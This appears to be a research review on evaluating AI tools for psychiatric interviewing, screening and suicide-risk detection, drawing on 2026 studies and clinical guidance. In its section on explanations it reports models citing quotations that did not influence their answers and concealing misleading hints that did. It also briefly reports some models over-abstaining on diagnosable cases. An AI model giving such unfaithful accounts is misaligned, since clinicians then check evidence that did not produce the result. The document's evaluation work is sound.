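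**Interview quality.** PsyCIDRA scored higher than direct prompting on rapport (4.03 against 3.81 out of 5) and conversational flow (4.01 against 3.70). It scored slightly lower on diagnostic inquiry, which covers symptoms, their course, their effect on daily life and other possible causes (3.53 against 3.68), but that difference could be due to chance. The two psychologists who rated the interviews disagreed most about the questions on medical causes and substance use. One rated the two versions almost equally, while the other gave PsyCIDRA 2.27 and direct prompting 3.35. An interview can therefore be pleasant and still omit important questions, but two raters are too few to establish how often this happens.

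At least one psychologist flagged poor handling of a crisis in two of the PsyCIDRA interviews and in none of the others. These numbers are too small for a comparison, but each failure could be serious. Of the 80 volunteers who answered questions about both comfort and distress, 15 said the conversation had increased their distress. Eleven of those 15 also said they had felt comfortable, so a single satisfaction score would have missed their distress.

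**Diagnosis.** The table gives the main results. The last two rows compare only the diagnostic stage, because both versions read the same transcripts.

| | Direct prompting | PsyCIDRA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first, 81 new simulated patients | 42 (52%) | 49 (60%) |
| Agreed with psychologists on whether to give a diagnosis, separate groups of volunteers | 34 of 52 (65%) | 39 of 49 (80%) |
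| The same, all 101 transcripts | 70 (69%) | 81 (80%) |
| Psychologists' diagnosis ranked first, 43 transcripts that supported one | 26 (60%) | 29 (67%) |

The clearest improvement is in the third row. The psychologists found no supportable diagnosis in 58 of the 101 transcripts, so a program that never gave a diagnosis would have agreed with them 57% of the time. Direct prompting gave a diagnosis in 31 of those 58 cases and PsyCIDRA in 19. PsyCIDRA also withheld a diagnosis in one of the 43 cases where the psychologists gave one. The differences in the other rows could be due to chance.

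PsyCIDRA had ranked the correct diagnosis first in 83% of cases with the simulated patients used during development. The fall to 60% with new patients may partly reflect a wider mix of disorders, which a clinic would also see. The development tests suggest that PsyCIDRA's questions contributed to its accuracy. Replacing only the direct interviewer with PsyCIDRA's raised the number of correct first diagnoses from 39 to 44 out of 53, while replacing only the diagnostic stage raised it to 40. With a cheaper model, however, the diagnostic stage made more difference. Allowing 24 exchanges instead of 16 did not increase the full system's score.

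The results from volunteers don't show how many illnesses the interviews missed, because the psychologists knew only what the volunteers had told the interviewer. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that their experts and the software could agree and still miss the same things. Seven volunteers reported a current diagnosis or follow-up by a professional, but for two of them the psychologists found no diagnosis that the transcript supported. Those two may have recovered with treatment, or the interviewer may not have asked the right questions.

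### Psychiatric intake at Johns Hopkins

Researchers can compare software with clinicians directly by having both interview the same simulated patient. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, used this method to study intake, the first structured conversation between a clinician and a new patient. Six psychiatrists and psychologists each interviewed one of two simulated patients by text for about 20 minutes. GPT-4o conducted ten interviews with the same two patients and could send as many messages as the clinicians had sent on average.

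Each patient had a safety concern, such as a risk of self-harm, and ten background facts for the interviewer to establish. In the table, a "positive" fact is one where the true answer was yes, for example that the patient had been treated before.

| | Clinicians | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Positive facts found | 7 of 18 (39%) | 22 of 25 (88%) |
| Definite answers that were correct | 30 of 30 (100%) | 74 of 78 (95%) |
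| Answers inferred without evidence | 5 of 18 (28%) | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| Safety concern identified | 3 of 6 (50%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Identified concerns described in adequate detail | 2 of 3 (67%) | 3 of 9 (33%) |

The ten facts behind the clinicians' 39% covered family history, work, home life, previous treatment and the use of alcohol, tobacco and other drugs. None was a symptom, so the score does not show that the clinicians missed most of what mattered. A clinician who spent the 20 minutes on hopelessness and suicidal thoughts could have conducted a good first conversation and still scored badly. Intakes at Johns Hopkins also routinely last more than an hour, and clinicians do not normally conduct them by typing. The result still suggests that software could collect background facts efficiently before an appointment, leaving the clinician more time for everything else.

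GPT-4o had a 90% detection rate for safety concerns but often handled them poorly. In six of its ten interviews, it changed the subject without acknowledging something worrying the patient had disclosed. One patient said they sometimes got tired of everything but were not going to do anything, and the model next asked about concentration. When the same patient gave a similarly evasive answer to a clinician, the clinician stayed on the subject for six turns, asking about hopelessness, passive thoughts of death and finally access to means.

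GPT-4o obtained adequate detail in 3 of 10 interviews and the clinicians in 2 of 6, which is almost the same proportion. The study included too few interviews to show which was safer overall. The clinicians more often missed the concern entirely, although they followed up a higher share of the concerns they identified. GPT-4o usually identified the concern but moved on without getting enough detail. A designer could address this by requiring certain follow-up questions or by alerting a clinician.

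The unsupported inferences were definite answers on topics that the transcript never raised. All were negative, such as assuming that a patient did not use a drug, and nearly all were correct, because most of these patients did not. The same assumptions would miss patients who do. Some of the inferences may have come from the scoring, because for the main comparison the researchers had GPT-4o fill in the answer form from every transcript, including the clinicians'.

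An overall score would hide these differences. If a hospital averaged the five rows of the table, after converting the third to the share of answers *not* inferred without evidence, GPT-4o would score 70% and the clinicians 66%. If the hospital gave more weight to background facts, GPT-4o would have a clear lead, and its questions about tobacco would offset its dropping the subject of suicide. Shi and colleagues recommend reporting each measure separately. A hospital could then set a minimum for each, so that a good result on one could not compensate for a dangerous result on another.

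GPT-4o is old by late 2026 standards, and a newer model might follow up better. GPT-4o's questioning style may matter too. It asked a question in every message, while the clinicians did so in 91% of theirs. When one clinician instead remarked that the patient could not fight their way out of the numbness, the patient disclosed more than they had in response to the previous question.

### Diagnosing, asking or abstaining

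At each point in the interview, the system must also choose whether to give a diagnosis, ask for more information, or abstain because the evidence is insufficient. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) introduces Safe-Psych, a test of this choice built from 1,048 anonymised notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital.

The researchers divided each note into up to five sections, covering, in order, symptoms on admission, psychiatric history, a psychiatrist's examination, psychological tests and other relevant diagnoses. Two psychiatrists read the whole note and decided whether it supported a diagnosis and, if so, which section first made one possible. A third settled disagreements about the diagnosis or about whether the evidence was sufficient.

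A model sees the first section and responds. If it asks for more information, it receives the next section, and if it gives a diagnosis, the test ends. Suppose the psychiatrists judged the third section to be the first sufficient one. The correct sequence is to ask, ask again and then diagnose, and a diagnosis after the first section counts as premature. If the whole note is insufficient, the model should keep asking and abstain at the end. The test measures two opposite errors:

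under-abstention = insufficient notes that the model diagnosed ÷ all insufficient notes

over-abstention = sufficient notes on which the model abstained ÷ all sufficient notes

When the models were given the complete note and allowed to abstain, most still diagnosed more than 60% of the insufficient cases. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, diagnosed over 90% of them. Mistral-3.1-24B made this error less often but abstained on nearly 60% of the sufficient notes. If 90 of 1,000 notes were insufficient, Mistral would abstain on almost 550 that a psychiatrist could have diagnosed. Choosing a more cautious model or prompt therefore means more unnecessary abstentions, much as lowering a screening threshold means more false positives.

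When the models received the notes section by section and the prompt did not mention asking for more information or abstaining, most diagnoses were premature, and premature diagnoses were less accurate than timely ones. In cases that called for more information after the first section, GPT-5.4 asked for it about a quarter of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash less than 10% of the time. The models had been instructed to provide a diagnosis, so they were partly following instructions. Premature diagnoses were much less common with a prompt that allowed the models to ask or abstain, but the models then failed to diagnose many cases.

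Safe-Psych is a better test of when to stop than of what to ask, because a model receives the next section whatever it requests, and a vague question works as well as a good one. The psychiatrists judged whether the evidence was sufficient after reading the whole note. Presacan and colleagues note that hindsight may have led them to accept a diagnosis too early, which would make the test lenient. The psychiatrists initially agreed that the evidence was insufficient in only 9% of notes, so the under-abstention figures are based on few cases.

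By the same measures, PsyCIDRA's diagnostic agent had an under-abstention rate of 33% (19 of 58) and an over-abstention rate of 2% (1 of 43). This looks much better than Safe-Psych's result, but PsyCIDRA's cases came from volunteers, most of whom had never received a diagnosis, while Safe-Psych's came from people in a psychiatric hospital.

A screening service also has to decide what happens to people when the system abstains, and a developer should include those people when reporting the system's results. Suppose a system assesses 100 ill people, flags 60, clears 10 and abstains on 30. Leaving out the abstentions gives a sensitivity of 86%, although the system flagged only 60% of the ill people. The 30 people it abstained on will get help only if an abstention leads to further questions or an appointment.

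### How well simulated patients predict real ones

Simulated patients are cheap, repeatable and cannot be harmed, but they can be too typical. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared patients simulated by 17 models with real people who had the same total scores on psychiatric questionnaires. Real people with the same PHQ-9 score often have different symptoms. Among those with totals from 15 to 24, between 47% and 62% reported all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts. The simulated patients, which were given only the severity of their depression, reported all eight at least 99% of the time.

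A test with such patients cannot show whether an interviewer recognises that a symptom is absent, because software that marked every symptom as present would be right almost every time. When the researchers gave the simulated patients the symptom profiles of real people, an AI assessor correctly identified 96% to 98% of the symptoms as present or absent, compared with 81% for a program that marked them all as present. These patients were more varied than the earlier ones, though less varied than real people.

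The Tehran and Johns Hopkins teams avoided the worst of this problem by giving their simulated patients detailed histories. But all of PsyCIDRA's patients had a disorder, and all those at Johns Hopkins had a safety concern, so neither team could measure how often its software would raise a false alarm about someone who was well or safe.

The best evidence for simulation comes from *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026), by the group that built the simulator the Johns Hopkins team adapted. Five AI interviewers talked to 450 real people and to simulated ones about weight management, Asian American identity and politics, or the use of AI at work. Interviewers that did well with simulated people also tended to do well with real ones, with an average correlation of 0.86 across 12 measures, where 1 would be a perfect match. The simulations also reproduced specific interviewer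 faults, such as repeatedly asking the same question.

Simulated participants matched real ones less closely on how comfortable they felt (0.60) and how they rated the experience (0.67). Simulated participants tended to say that they did not want to discuss something, which prompted the interviewer to move on. Real people more often kept quiet and complained in the survey afterwards. This difference could matter a great deal in psychiatry, where a patient may hide suicidal thoughts or drug use without showing reluctance. Ivey and colleagues also excluded hostile participants and those with mental or physical impairments, so their results do not show that the method works for psychiatric patients.

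In general medicine, simulated users have poorly predicted how real people do with language models. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them to work out what was wrong and where to seek help. Three older models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full scenario, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35%. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the person's first message left out important information. When language models replaced the human participants, the results were better and less varied, and only weakly predicted how real people had done.

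Differences in what the two studies measured may explain much of their disagreement. Ivey and colleagues mostly measured what an interviewer did and how much relevant information it collected when it led the conversation. Bean and colleagues measured whether people reached the right answer when they had to decide what to tell the model. An AI psychiatric interviewer leads the conversation, but its accuracy also depends on what people choose to tell it.

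Failures with simulated patients are therefore more informative than successes. If an interviewer repeatedly changes the subject after a simulated patient mentions suicide, a hospital has good reason to reject it or have it fixed, and can repeat the test whenever the model or prompt changes. If the interviewer passes, the hospital still needs to try it with real patients under supervision and have clinicians interview the same patients independently. The hospital could then count the illnesses the AI missed and check the transcripts to see whether it had asked about their symptoms.

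## Whether a screener gives stable answers and its real reasons

A hospital can count missed illnesses to measure how a system performs across many patients. A clinician looking at one patient's result also needs to know whether the system would give the same result again, and whether its stated reasons are the ones that produced the result.

Researchers can test four properties separately. A screener is repeatable if the same transcript gives the same result each time. It is robust to transcription errors if small speech-recognition mistakes do not change the result. Its explanation is grounded if the words it quotes are in the transcript, and faithful if those words influenced the result.

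An explanation can be grounded in the interview without being faithful to how the model reached its answer, because a suitable quotation is usually easy to find. Most people who talk about their lives for half an hour mention a bad night or a cancelled plan, so a model can quote them accurately and plausibly even if it based its answer on something else. For example, it may have used the interviewer's questions. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect depression from those questions alone. On a set of Italian interviews, one model scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, while the same kind of model trained on the participants' answers scored 0.79. In American interviews, the models relied on questions such as "Do you still go to therapy?"

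The questions did not always work better than the answers, and a general-purpose model not trained on a particular script may not learn this shortcut. But if a screener did rely on the therapy question and then quoted the patient saying "I'm always tired" as its reason, a clinician would find the quotation in the transcript and could not tell that it had played no part in the result.

### Repeated runs and transcription errors

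Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, used recordings of 111 people in Scotland describing their daily lives during the COVID-19 lockdown. The recordings lasted one to two minutes and averaged about 150 words. On the same day, the speakers completed the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale, a questionnaire that scores anxiety and depression separately, each from 0 to 21. A score of 8 to 10 is borderline, and 11 or more is in the clinical range.

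Three fairly small open models estimated both scores and listed keywords from the transcript that had supposedly influenced each estimate. The researchers gave each model a human transcript and transcripts from three versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition software, and ran every combination three times. In the table, agreement between runs is measured by an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect and below 0.5 is usually considered poor. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for anxiety and the second for depression.

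| | Phi-4 | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between runs, human transcript | 0.89 or more | 0.95 or more | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Agreement between runs, least accurate Whisper | 0.89 or more | 0.95 or more | 0.36, 0.38 |
| Scores that Whisper moved by one point or less | 73–81% | 79–80% | 37–46% |
| Correlation with the questionnaire, human transcript | 0.47, 0.56 | 0.48, 0.48 | 0.45, 0.48 |
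| Cited keywords found in the transcript | 93%, 94% | 94%, 95% | 77%, 81% |

Llama's runs agreed fairly well on human transcripts but poorly on transcripts from the least accurate version of Whisper. All three runs used the same faulty transcript, so the errors somehow made the model's own output vary more. Even for the two steadier models, using Whisper transcripts changed about a fifth to a quarter of the scores by more than one point, enough to move someone from the normal range to the borderline range. These scores were averages of three runs, and single runs would probably vary more.

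Gemma was the most repeatable model, but its estimates agreed only moderately with the questionnaire. A developer can make any model more repeatable by turning off random sampling, so that the model always picks the most probable next word. This keeps the answer the same across repeated runs, but doesn't make it more accurate or less sensitive to small changes in wording.

Loweimi and colleagues suggest that speech recognition can even help. Phi-4's anxiety estimates correlated slightly better with the questionnaire when they were based on transcripts from the least accurate version of Whisper (0.50 against 0.47). They attribute this to Whisper dropping hesitations such as "erm", which Phi-4 had wrongly treated as signs of anxiety. The evidence for this is thin, because the most accurate version of Whisper also dropped words yet lowered the correlation to 0.43, and differences of this size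 among 111 people could easily be due to chance.

The three versions of Whisper had word error rates of 8.6% to 10.1%. The word error rate is

(words replaced + words left out + words added) ÷ words actually spoken.

Speech-recognition software may make many more errors in clinics. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) reports a word error rate of 45.2% for recordings of ordinary primary care appointments, although poor audio and the placeholders for names in the human transcripts probably inflated it. The rate also counts every word equally. If the software drops "not" from "I'm not coping" in a 150-word recording, the error rate rises by only 0.7 percentage points, but the sentence now means the opposite. *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (2026) warns that the software can also add phrases nobody spoke. A screener could then quote an invented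 sentence from the transcript, and only someone who listened to the recording would notice. A developer should therefore test the whole system on recordings from the clinics that will use it, and check separately for errors in negations and in statements about suicide.

### What the cited keywords show

The last part of the study by Loweimi and colleagues, which they call a test of "evidence faithfulness", measured grounding. They checked whether each cited keyword appeared in the transcript, exactly or nearly, and whether the same keywords came up again in other runs and other models. They did not test whether a keyword had influenced the score. Llama did worst on grounding because it often gave labels such as "social withdrawal" instead of the speaker's words. Some of those labels may have been fair summaries rather than inventions.

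The models agreed on scores much more than on keywords. Phi-4's and Gemma's anxiety scores had a correlation of 0.87. Keyword overlap between models (the number of keywords two lists share divided by the number of distinct keywords across both lists) averaged between 0.07 and 0.25. If two models each list five keywords and have one in common, the overlap is 1 ÷ 9, or 0.11. This measure is strict, because two models that quote different sentences about the same worry have an overlap of zero. Even so, Loweimi and colleagues have good grounds to warn against presenting one model's keywords as *the* reason for a score.

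One recommendation is to rely on keywords that recur across runs or models. This would remove some stray choices, but models can agree on a keyword that had no influence on their answers. "Erm" was prominent in the anxiety keywords of all three models, but the prompt had named it as an example of what to look for, which may explain the agreement.

A real quotation may also be too weak to support the conclusion. *EviDial* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,744 cases and found that in 83% of them the interview transcript lacked enough evidence to tell whether the person had a particular symptom. When three small models predicted symptoms in 87 of these cases, between 69% and 97% of the *correct* predictions lacked enough support, depending on the model and prompt. Requiring the model to quote the patient did not solve the problem. The 83% figure depends heavily on which interviews were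 used, since transcripts of Chinese psychiatric interviews had enough evidence for 74% of the symptoms and those of American research interviews for only 2%. Language models judged whether the evidence was sufficient, but when people reviewed 120 of these judgements, the share of correct predictions without enough support hardly changed.

### Psychosis-risk interviews at Oxford and King's College London

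Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, had experts compare a model's explanations with the transcripts. (This is not the Zhu who led the Kent State study.) The study looked at people at clinical high risk of psychosis, who have milder forms of psychotic symptoms such as suspiciousness or hearing voices. In the interview that identifies them, which can take more than two hours, a trained researcher rates the severity and frequency of 15 kinds of symptom from 0 to 6.

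The team had human transcripts of the first 30 minutes of interviews with 373 people, some of whom had several visits. They divided the transcripts by symptom and gave the sections to 11 open models running on the universities' own computers. For each section, a model gave the two ratings and a summary of three to five sentences citing the evidence. The team then applied the criteria for high risk to the ratings.

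The best model, Llama-3.3-70B, was right for 80% of 556 visits, with a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 58%. These rates imply that about 349 of the visits met the criteria, so flagging every visit would have been right 63% of the time. If the model performed equally well in a service where 10% of people were at high risk, about 20% of its positive results would be correct. It might do worse, because the comparison group included healthy volunteers, while people who come to a clinic often have other disorders that are harder to distinguish from psychosis risk.

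Most of the models tended to overrate mild symptoms. Two experts examined the 15 sections where the models' scores differed most from the researchers' scores. In eight, the models had treated ordinary experiences as pathological. For example, someone who has been bullied and is now wary of people could receive a high score for suspiciousness. In four, the person had mentioned symptoms that belonged in a different section. In two, the experts thought the models' scores were correct given the transcript. These were the largest disagreements, so the proportions may not hold for errors in general.

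Performance also varied by site. At 58% of the sites, Llama's sensitivity to individual symptoms differed by more than 10 percentage points from its sensitivity in Melbourne, the largest site. It was 38 points lower in Hartford and 29 points lower at Penn. The size of the Hartford gap is very uncertain, with a likely range of 11 to 66 points, but a hospital could not assume that the average applied to its own patients. Differences in recruitment or interviewing style may be responsible. The paper describes the differences between age groups as small, although sensitivity differed by 16 points between people under 18 and adults.

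The experts also checked a tenth of Llama's summaries. They judged that 93% fully represented the transcript, and none left out a safety concern. In 2.7%, the model invented something that affected the score, usually that a symptom was distressing or interfered with daily life. The patient had not said so, but the scoring instructions in the prompt mentioned distress and impairment, which a diagnosis generally requires.

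The 2.7% is a rate per summary, and each visit produced about eight summaries. If the errors occurred independently, about 20% of visits would have at least one. The share would be lower if the errors were concentrated in a few patients. The experts counted only invented details that affected the score, so the total may have been higher.

This check covered grounding, but the study did not test whether the cited evidence influenced the ratings. The required output listed severity first, then frequency, then the summary. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so the summary could not have contributed to the ratings. It may still correctly describe what in the transcript led to them. Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues ran each model once, with random sampling turned off. They used human transcripts, so they did not test robustness to speech-recognition errors either.

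### Removing the cited sentence

A direct test of influence is to delete the cited sentence, run the model again and see whether the result changes. Suppose a patient says the following (the transcript and all the numbers are invented):

"I went back to work in March. I used to run every weekend, but now I can't see the point. My sister comes round most Sundays. My therapist moved away in the spring."

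Two screeners each give a 70% probability of depression and quote the sentence about running. The tester runs each version of the transcript ten times and averages the results. The averages for the full transcript vary by no more than two points.

| Version of the transcript | Screener A | Screener B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70% | 70% |
| Without the cited sentence about running | 45% | 69% |
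| Without the sentence about the sister | 71% | 71% |
| Without the sentence about the therapist | 66% | 41% |

Only A's explanation is faithful, although both are grounded and seem equally sensible. Removing the sentence A cites changes its result by 25 points, compared with an average of 2.5 points for the two it doesn't cite. Removing the sentence B cites changes its result by 1 point, compared with an average of 15 points for the others. B's result depends on the mention of a therapist, which its explanation leaves out.

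Deleting any sentence shortens the transcript and may affect the model's output, so the tester also needs to delete uncited sentences for comparison. These should be about as long as the cited one, and the tester should repeat the procedure on many transcripts. Comparing probabilities is better than comparing "Yes" or "No" answers, because a sentence can have a substantial influence without reversing the answer.

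The test can miss a sentence that did influence the result. If the patient had also said "nothing interests me any more", deleting either sentence alone might change very little, because the other would still show the loss of interest, so the tester would have to delete both. A deletion can also leave a later "it" with nothing to refer to, and a visible gap may reveal to the model that something is missing. Replacing the sentence with "I still run every weekend" avoids the gap but adds evidence of good health, so the result will probably change more than it would after a deletion.

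Even if deleting a sentence clearly changes the probability, this shows only that the sentence mattered. The change might have come from the word "weekend" and not from the loss of interest. When a screener clears someone because it found no symptoms, there may be nothing to delete. The tester can instead add a clear symptom and check that the probability rises. This check matters most for finding out why a screener misses cases.

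### How models do on such tests

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 answer 100 medical exam questions and support each step of their reasoning with an exact quotation from the question. When the researchers blacked out one quotation at a time, the answer changed only about 10% of the time. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six other models and found that removing a cited clinical concept changed the answer in 23% of cases.

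These percentages probably understate how often the cited evidence mattered. Exam questions contain several clues to the same answer. In one question, Afolabi and colleagues blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still included the baby's several hospital stays for bacterial infections. The model can also become less sure of a multiple-choice answer without changing it.

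Bolla and colleagues found that when a model answered consistently, the concepts it cited were less likely to be necessary for its answer. They suggest that such a model may be relying on a stable shortcut, but repeated clues may also explain the result. If a question is easy and contains many clues, the answer will be consistent and no single clue will be essential. A model that often changes its answer will also sometimes do so by chance after a concept is deleted, which makes that concept look necessary. The result does show that testing repeatability cannot replace testing whether the cited concepts influence the answer.

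In *SAE-Audit* (2026), language models read clinical trial protocols, predicted the trials' outcomes as probabilities, and quoted passages from the protocols as support. For 37% of the protocols, one model gave exactly the same probability after the researchers deleted every passage it had quoted.

Misleading hints provide the clearest evidence of unfaithful explanations, because researchers know what changed the answer. When Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question naming a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Almost none of ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations mentioned the hint, while about half of Claude's did. A psychiatric screener might likewise adopt a suspected diagnosis from a referral letter and then justify it with quotations from the patient. A developer can check for this by changing the diagnosis in the letter while keeping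 the interview the same.

A model's written reasoning can also omit evidence that influenced its answer. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model predicted events from news articles, and the researchers removed one article at a time. Removing an article clearly changed the forecast in 460 cases, but in 107 of these (23%), the written reasoning did not change beyond its normal variation.

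None of these removal tests used psychiatric interviews, so the percentages are not estimates for screeners. Ishikawa and Duke (2026) also found evidence that symptoms do influence depression models. In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, they compared different passages from the same 275 people and found that text-based models gave much higher scores to passages full of symptoms. But a model can respond to symptoms in general and still cite the wrong sentence for a particular patient.

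### Clinicians' explanations are imperfect too

Defenders of these systems can reasonably reply that clinicians do not meet this standard either. A psychiatrist may form an impression in the first few minutes and find reasons for it later. Trained raters also disagree. Their agreement on older versions of the psychosis-risk interview was 0.79 to 0.88, not far above the 0.74 and 0.75 between Llama and the researchers. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, 108 early-career clinicians watched simulated interviews and tended to infer symptoms that an expert panel did not find. The models, which had only transcripts, more often rated a symptom as impossible to assess.

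It would be unfair to reject a screener only because its explanations are sometimes unfaithful. A service could judge a screener that gave only a score by its sensitivity and specificity, as it would a blood test. Unfaithful explanations become a problem when a developer offers explanations as a safeguard, arguing that a clinician can read the reasons and catch mistakes. They weaken that safeguard because the clinician checks evidence that did not produce the result. Under some laws, it also matters whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation.

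Colleagues can question a psychiatrist about a doubtful case, and another psychiatrist may not have the same blind spot, whereas a widely used model can repeat one mistake in thousands of patients. But software is easier to test. A developer can remove one sentence from an interview and have the model assess the patient again, as often as necessary, which is impossible with a psychiatrist who has already heard the sentence.

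Human reviewers cannot replace tests of whether a model's explanation gives its real reasons for a score. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026), three trained graduate students checked 359 claims from a model's explanations. They agreed moderately on whether the patient's words supported a claim (0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but hardly at all on whether the model had judged the severity correctly (0.04). Experienced clinicians might agree more, but they too would see only the transcript and the explanation, which cannot show whether a quotation influenced the score.

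Until a screener passes a removal test on interviews like those it will assess, its developer should present the quotations as passages worth reading, not as the reasons for the score. The clinician would then have good reason to read the rest of the transcript too.

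## Detecting suicide risk in real conversations

A clinician who doubts a depression score can usually wait until the next day to read the transcript, but if the patient has mentioned suicide, that may be too late. Software can look for suicide risk either by recognising that someone is expressing suicidal thoughts now or by predicting that they will attempt suicide later.

Clinicians can check whether software recognised suicidal thoughts by reading the conversation. Researchers have to follow people for months or years to check whether it predicted suicide attempts. Software that does the first well may not do the second well, because many people with suicidal thoughts never make an attempt. NHS England's 2025 guidance, *Staying safe from suicide*, also points to evidence that many people who act on a suicidal impulse had no plan or intention to do so even minutes earlier. They might have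 said nothing that the software could recognise.

### Why prediction fails

Suppose that 50 of 10,000 people will attempt suicide in the next year, and that a test predicts attempts with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85, the PHQ-9's figures for detecting depression. The test would flag about 43 of the 50 and miss the other seven or so. It would also flag 15% of the 9,950 people who will not attempt suicide. Of the roughly 1,535 people flagged, fewer than 3% would attempt suicide.

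Existing algorithms have better specificity, but most of the people they flag would still not attempt suicide. The meta-analysis *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* covered 53 studies, with sensitivity of 45% to 82% and specificity of 91% to 95%. A test with the best figure from each range would flag about 540 of the 10,000 people, of whom 41 would attempt suicide. In populations where the outcome is very rare, the meta-analysis estimated a positive predictive value of 0.1%, or one correct flag in a thousand.

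The *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023) puts the positive predictive value of suicide risk tools below 5%. Its conclusion that the tools are "wrong over 95% of the time" applies only to the people they flag, not to everyone they assess.

A test with a low predictive value can still be useful. In the example, the test gives about 35 false alarms for each attempt it correctly predicts, and many people would accept that ratio to prevent an attempt. But accepting it assumes that a service can prevent the attempts it predicts, and that its help does not harm the people it flags wrongly.

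The US Preventive Services Task Force, in *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023), describes discouraging results from a trial of 18,882 adults whose answers to the PHQ-9 question on suicidal thoughts suggested a raised risk. Extra care management made no clear difference to suicide attempts. People offered online skills training attempted suicide at a rate about 29% higher than those receiving usual care, although the true increase could be anywhere from 2% to 64%.

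### Official advice in England and the United States

*Self-harm* (2022), a guideline from NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the NHS, tells professionals not to use risk assessment tools or scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or can be discharged. It also tells them not to sort people into low, medium and high risk for either purpose. It advises them to focus instead on the person's needs and how to support their immediate and long-term safety. NICE still listed the guideline in May 2026.

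The guideline covers people who have self-harmed. NHS England applies the same approach to all mental health practitioners and calls fixed risk categories "unacceptable". Its main statistic is that four in five people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services had been rated as low or no risk at their last contact. This is a good reason not to reassure anyone based on such a rating, but it doesn't prove that the ratings are uninformative. If services rated 95% of all patients as low or no risk, the other 5% would account for a fifth of the deaths, four times their share of patients.

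Studies summarised in the University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* found that most scales used after self-harm did no better than the clinician's or patient's own rating, and some did much worse. But Seyedsalehi and Fazel, in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, object that NICE's review included very little evidence and drew conclusions that were too strong. A better tool might one day justify an exception to the advice against using such tools, though its developer would face the same low base rates of suicide.

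An AI screener that rated patients as "low risk" and used the rating to decide who got an appointment would go against NICE's advice. Alerting staff that a patient has just described wanting to die is different, because the alert reports what the patient said. It could also help professionals establish as soon as possible whether there is immediate concern about the person's safety, as NICE asks them to do. If the software finds no suicidal statements, it should report that instead of "low risk", which is a much stronger claim.

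In 2023 the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) recommended screening adults for depression, but it found insufficient evidence to recommend for or against suicide-risk screening in adults with no recognised signs of risk. In three studies of 1,801 people, most questionnaires for suicidal thoughts had a sensitivity and specificity above 0.80 at one or more thresholds, but the USPSTF lacked evidence that screening helps. It found one two-week trial, in 443 patients who had screened positive for depression. Suicidal thoughts did not differ significantly between patients who were screened for suicide risk and those who were not, and there was only one suicide attempt.

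Supporters of screening can point out that 83% of Americans who die by suicide saw a primary care clinician in the previous year. The US Department of Veterans Affairs recommends screening all veterans. Any service that uses the PHQ-9 already asks about suicidal thoughts, so it needs a plan for responding to patients who report them.

### Slingshot AI's audit of 20,000 conversations

Researchers often test how chatbots respond to suicidal users by simulating the users. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), six clinicians employed by the mental health company Spring Health rated 90 conversations generated from ten invented profiles. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot for mental health support.

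Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, ran the study and had a strong commercial interest in the result. The company had raised $93 million, according to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025), which is about a different app. Four of the six authors are Slingshot employees, and the company helped fund the research of a fifth. The paper states that the funders had no role in interpreting the data, but Slingshot employees wrote the first draft.

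The Ash app has two safeguards. Its conversational model is trained to recognise risk and refer people to crisis services such as 988, the US suicide and crisis line. Separately, a safety classifier reads the user's messages in two stages. The first compares numerical representations of the text and is designed to miss as little as possible. A slower language model then removes false alarms. If this model confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach a person.

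To find what the classifier had missed, the researchers ran another language model, the judge, four times on each conversation to flag any risk of suicide or self-harm. Two psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not, and a third settled disagreements. In September 2025, one flag out of four triggered a review. This produced more work than the clinicians could sustain, so in December the researchers required three flags.

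| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as involving risk | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The classifier alone would not have been enough. Among the conversations the judge had flagged, it missed 80 confirmed cases and caught 456 others. Even if all 456 involved real risk, it caught only 85% of the genuine cases in that group. The conversational model gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed cases.

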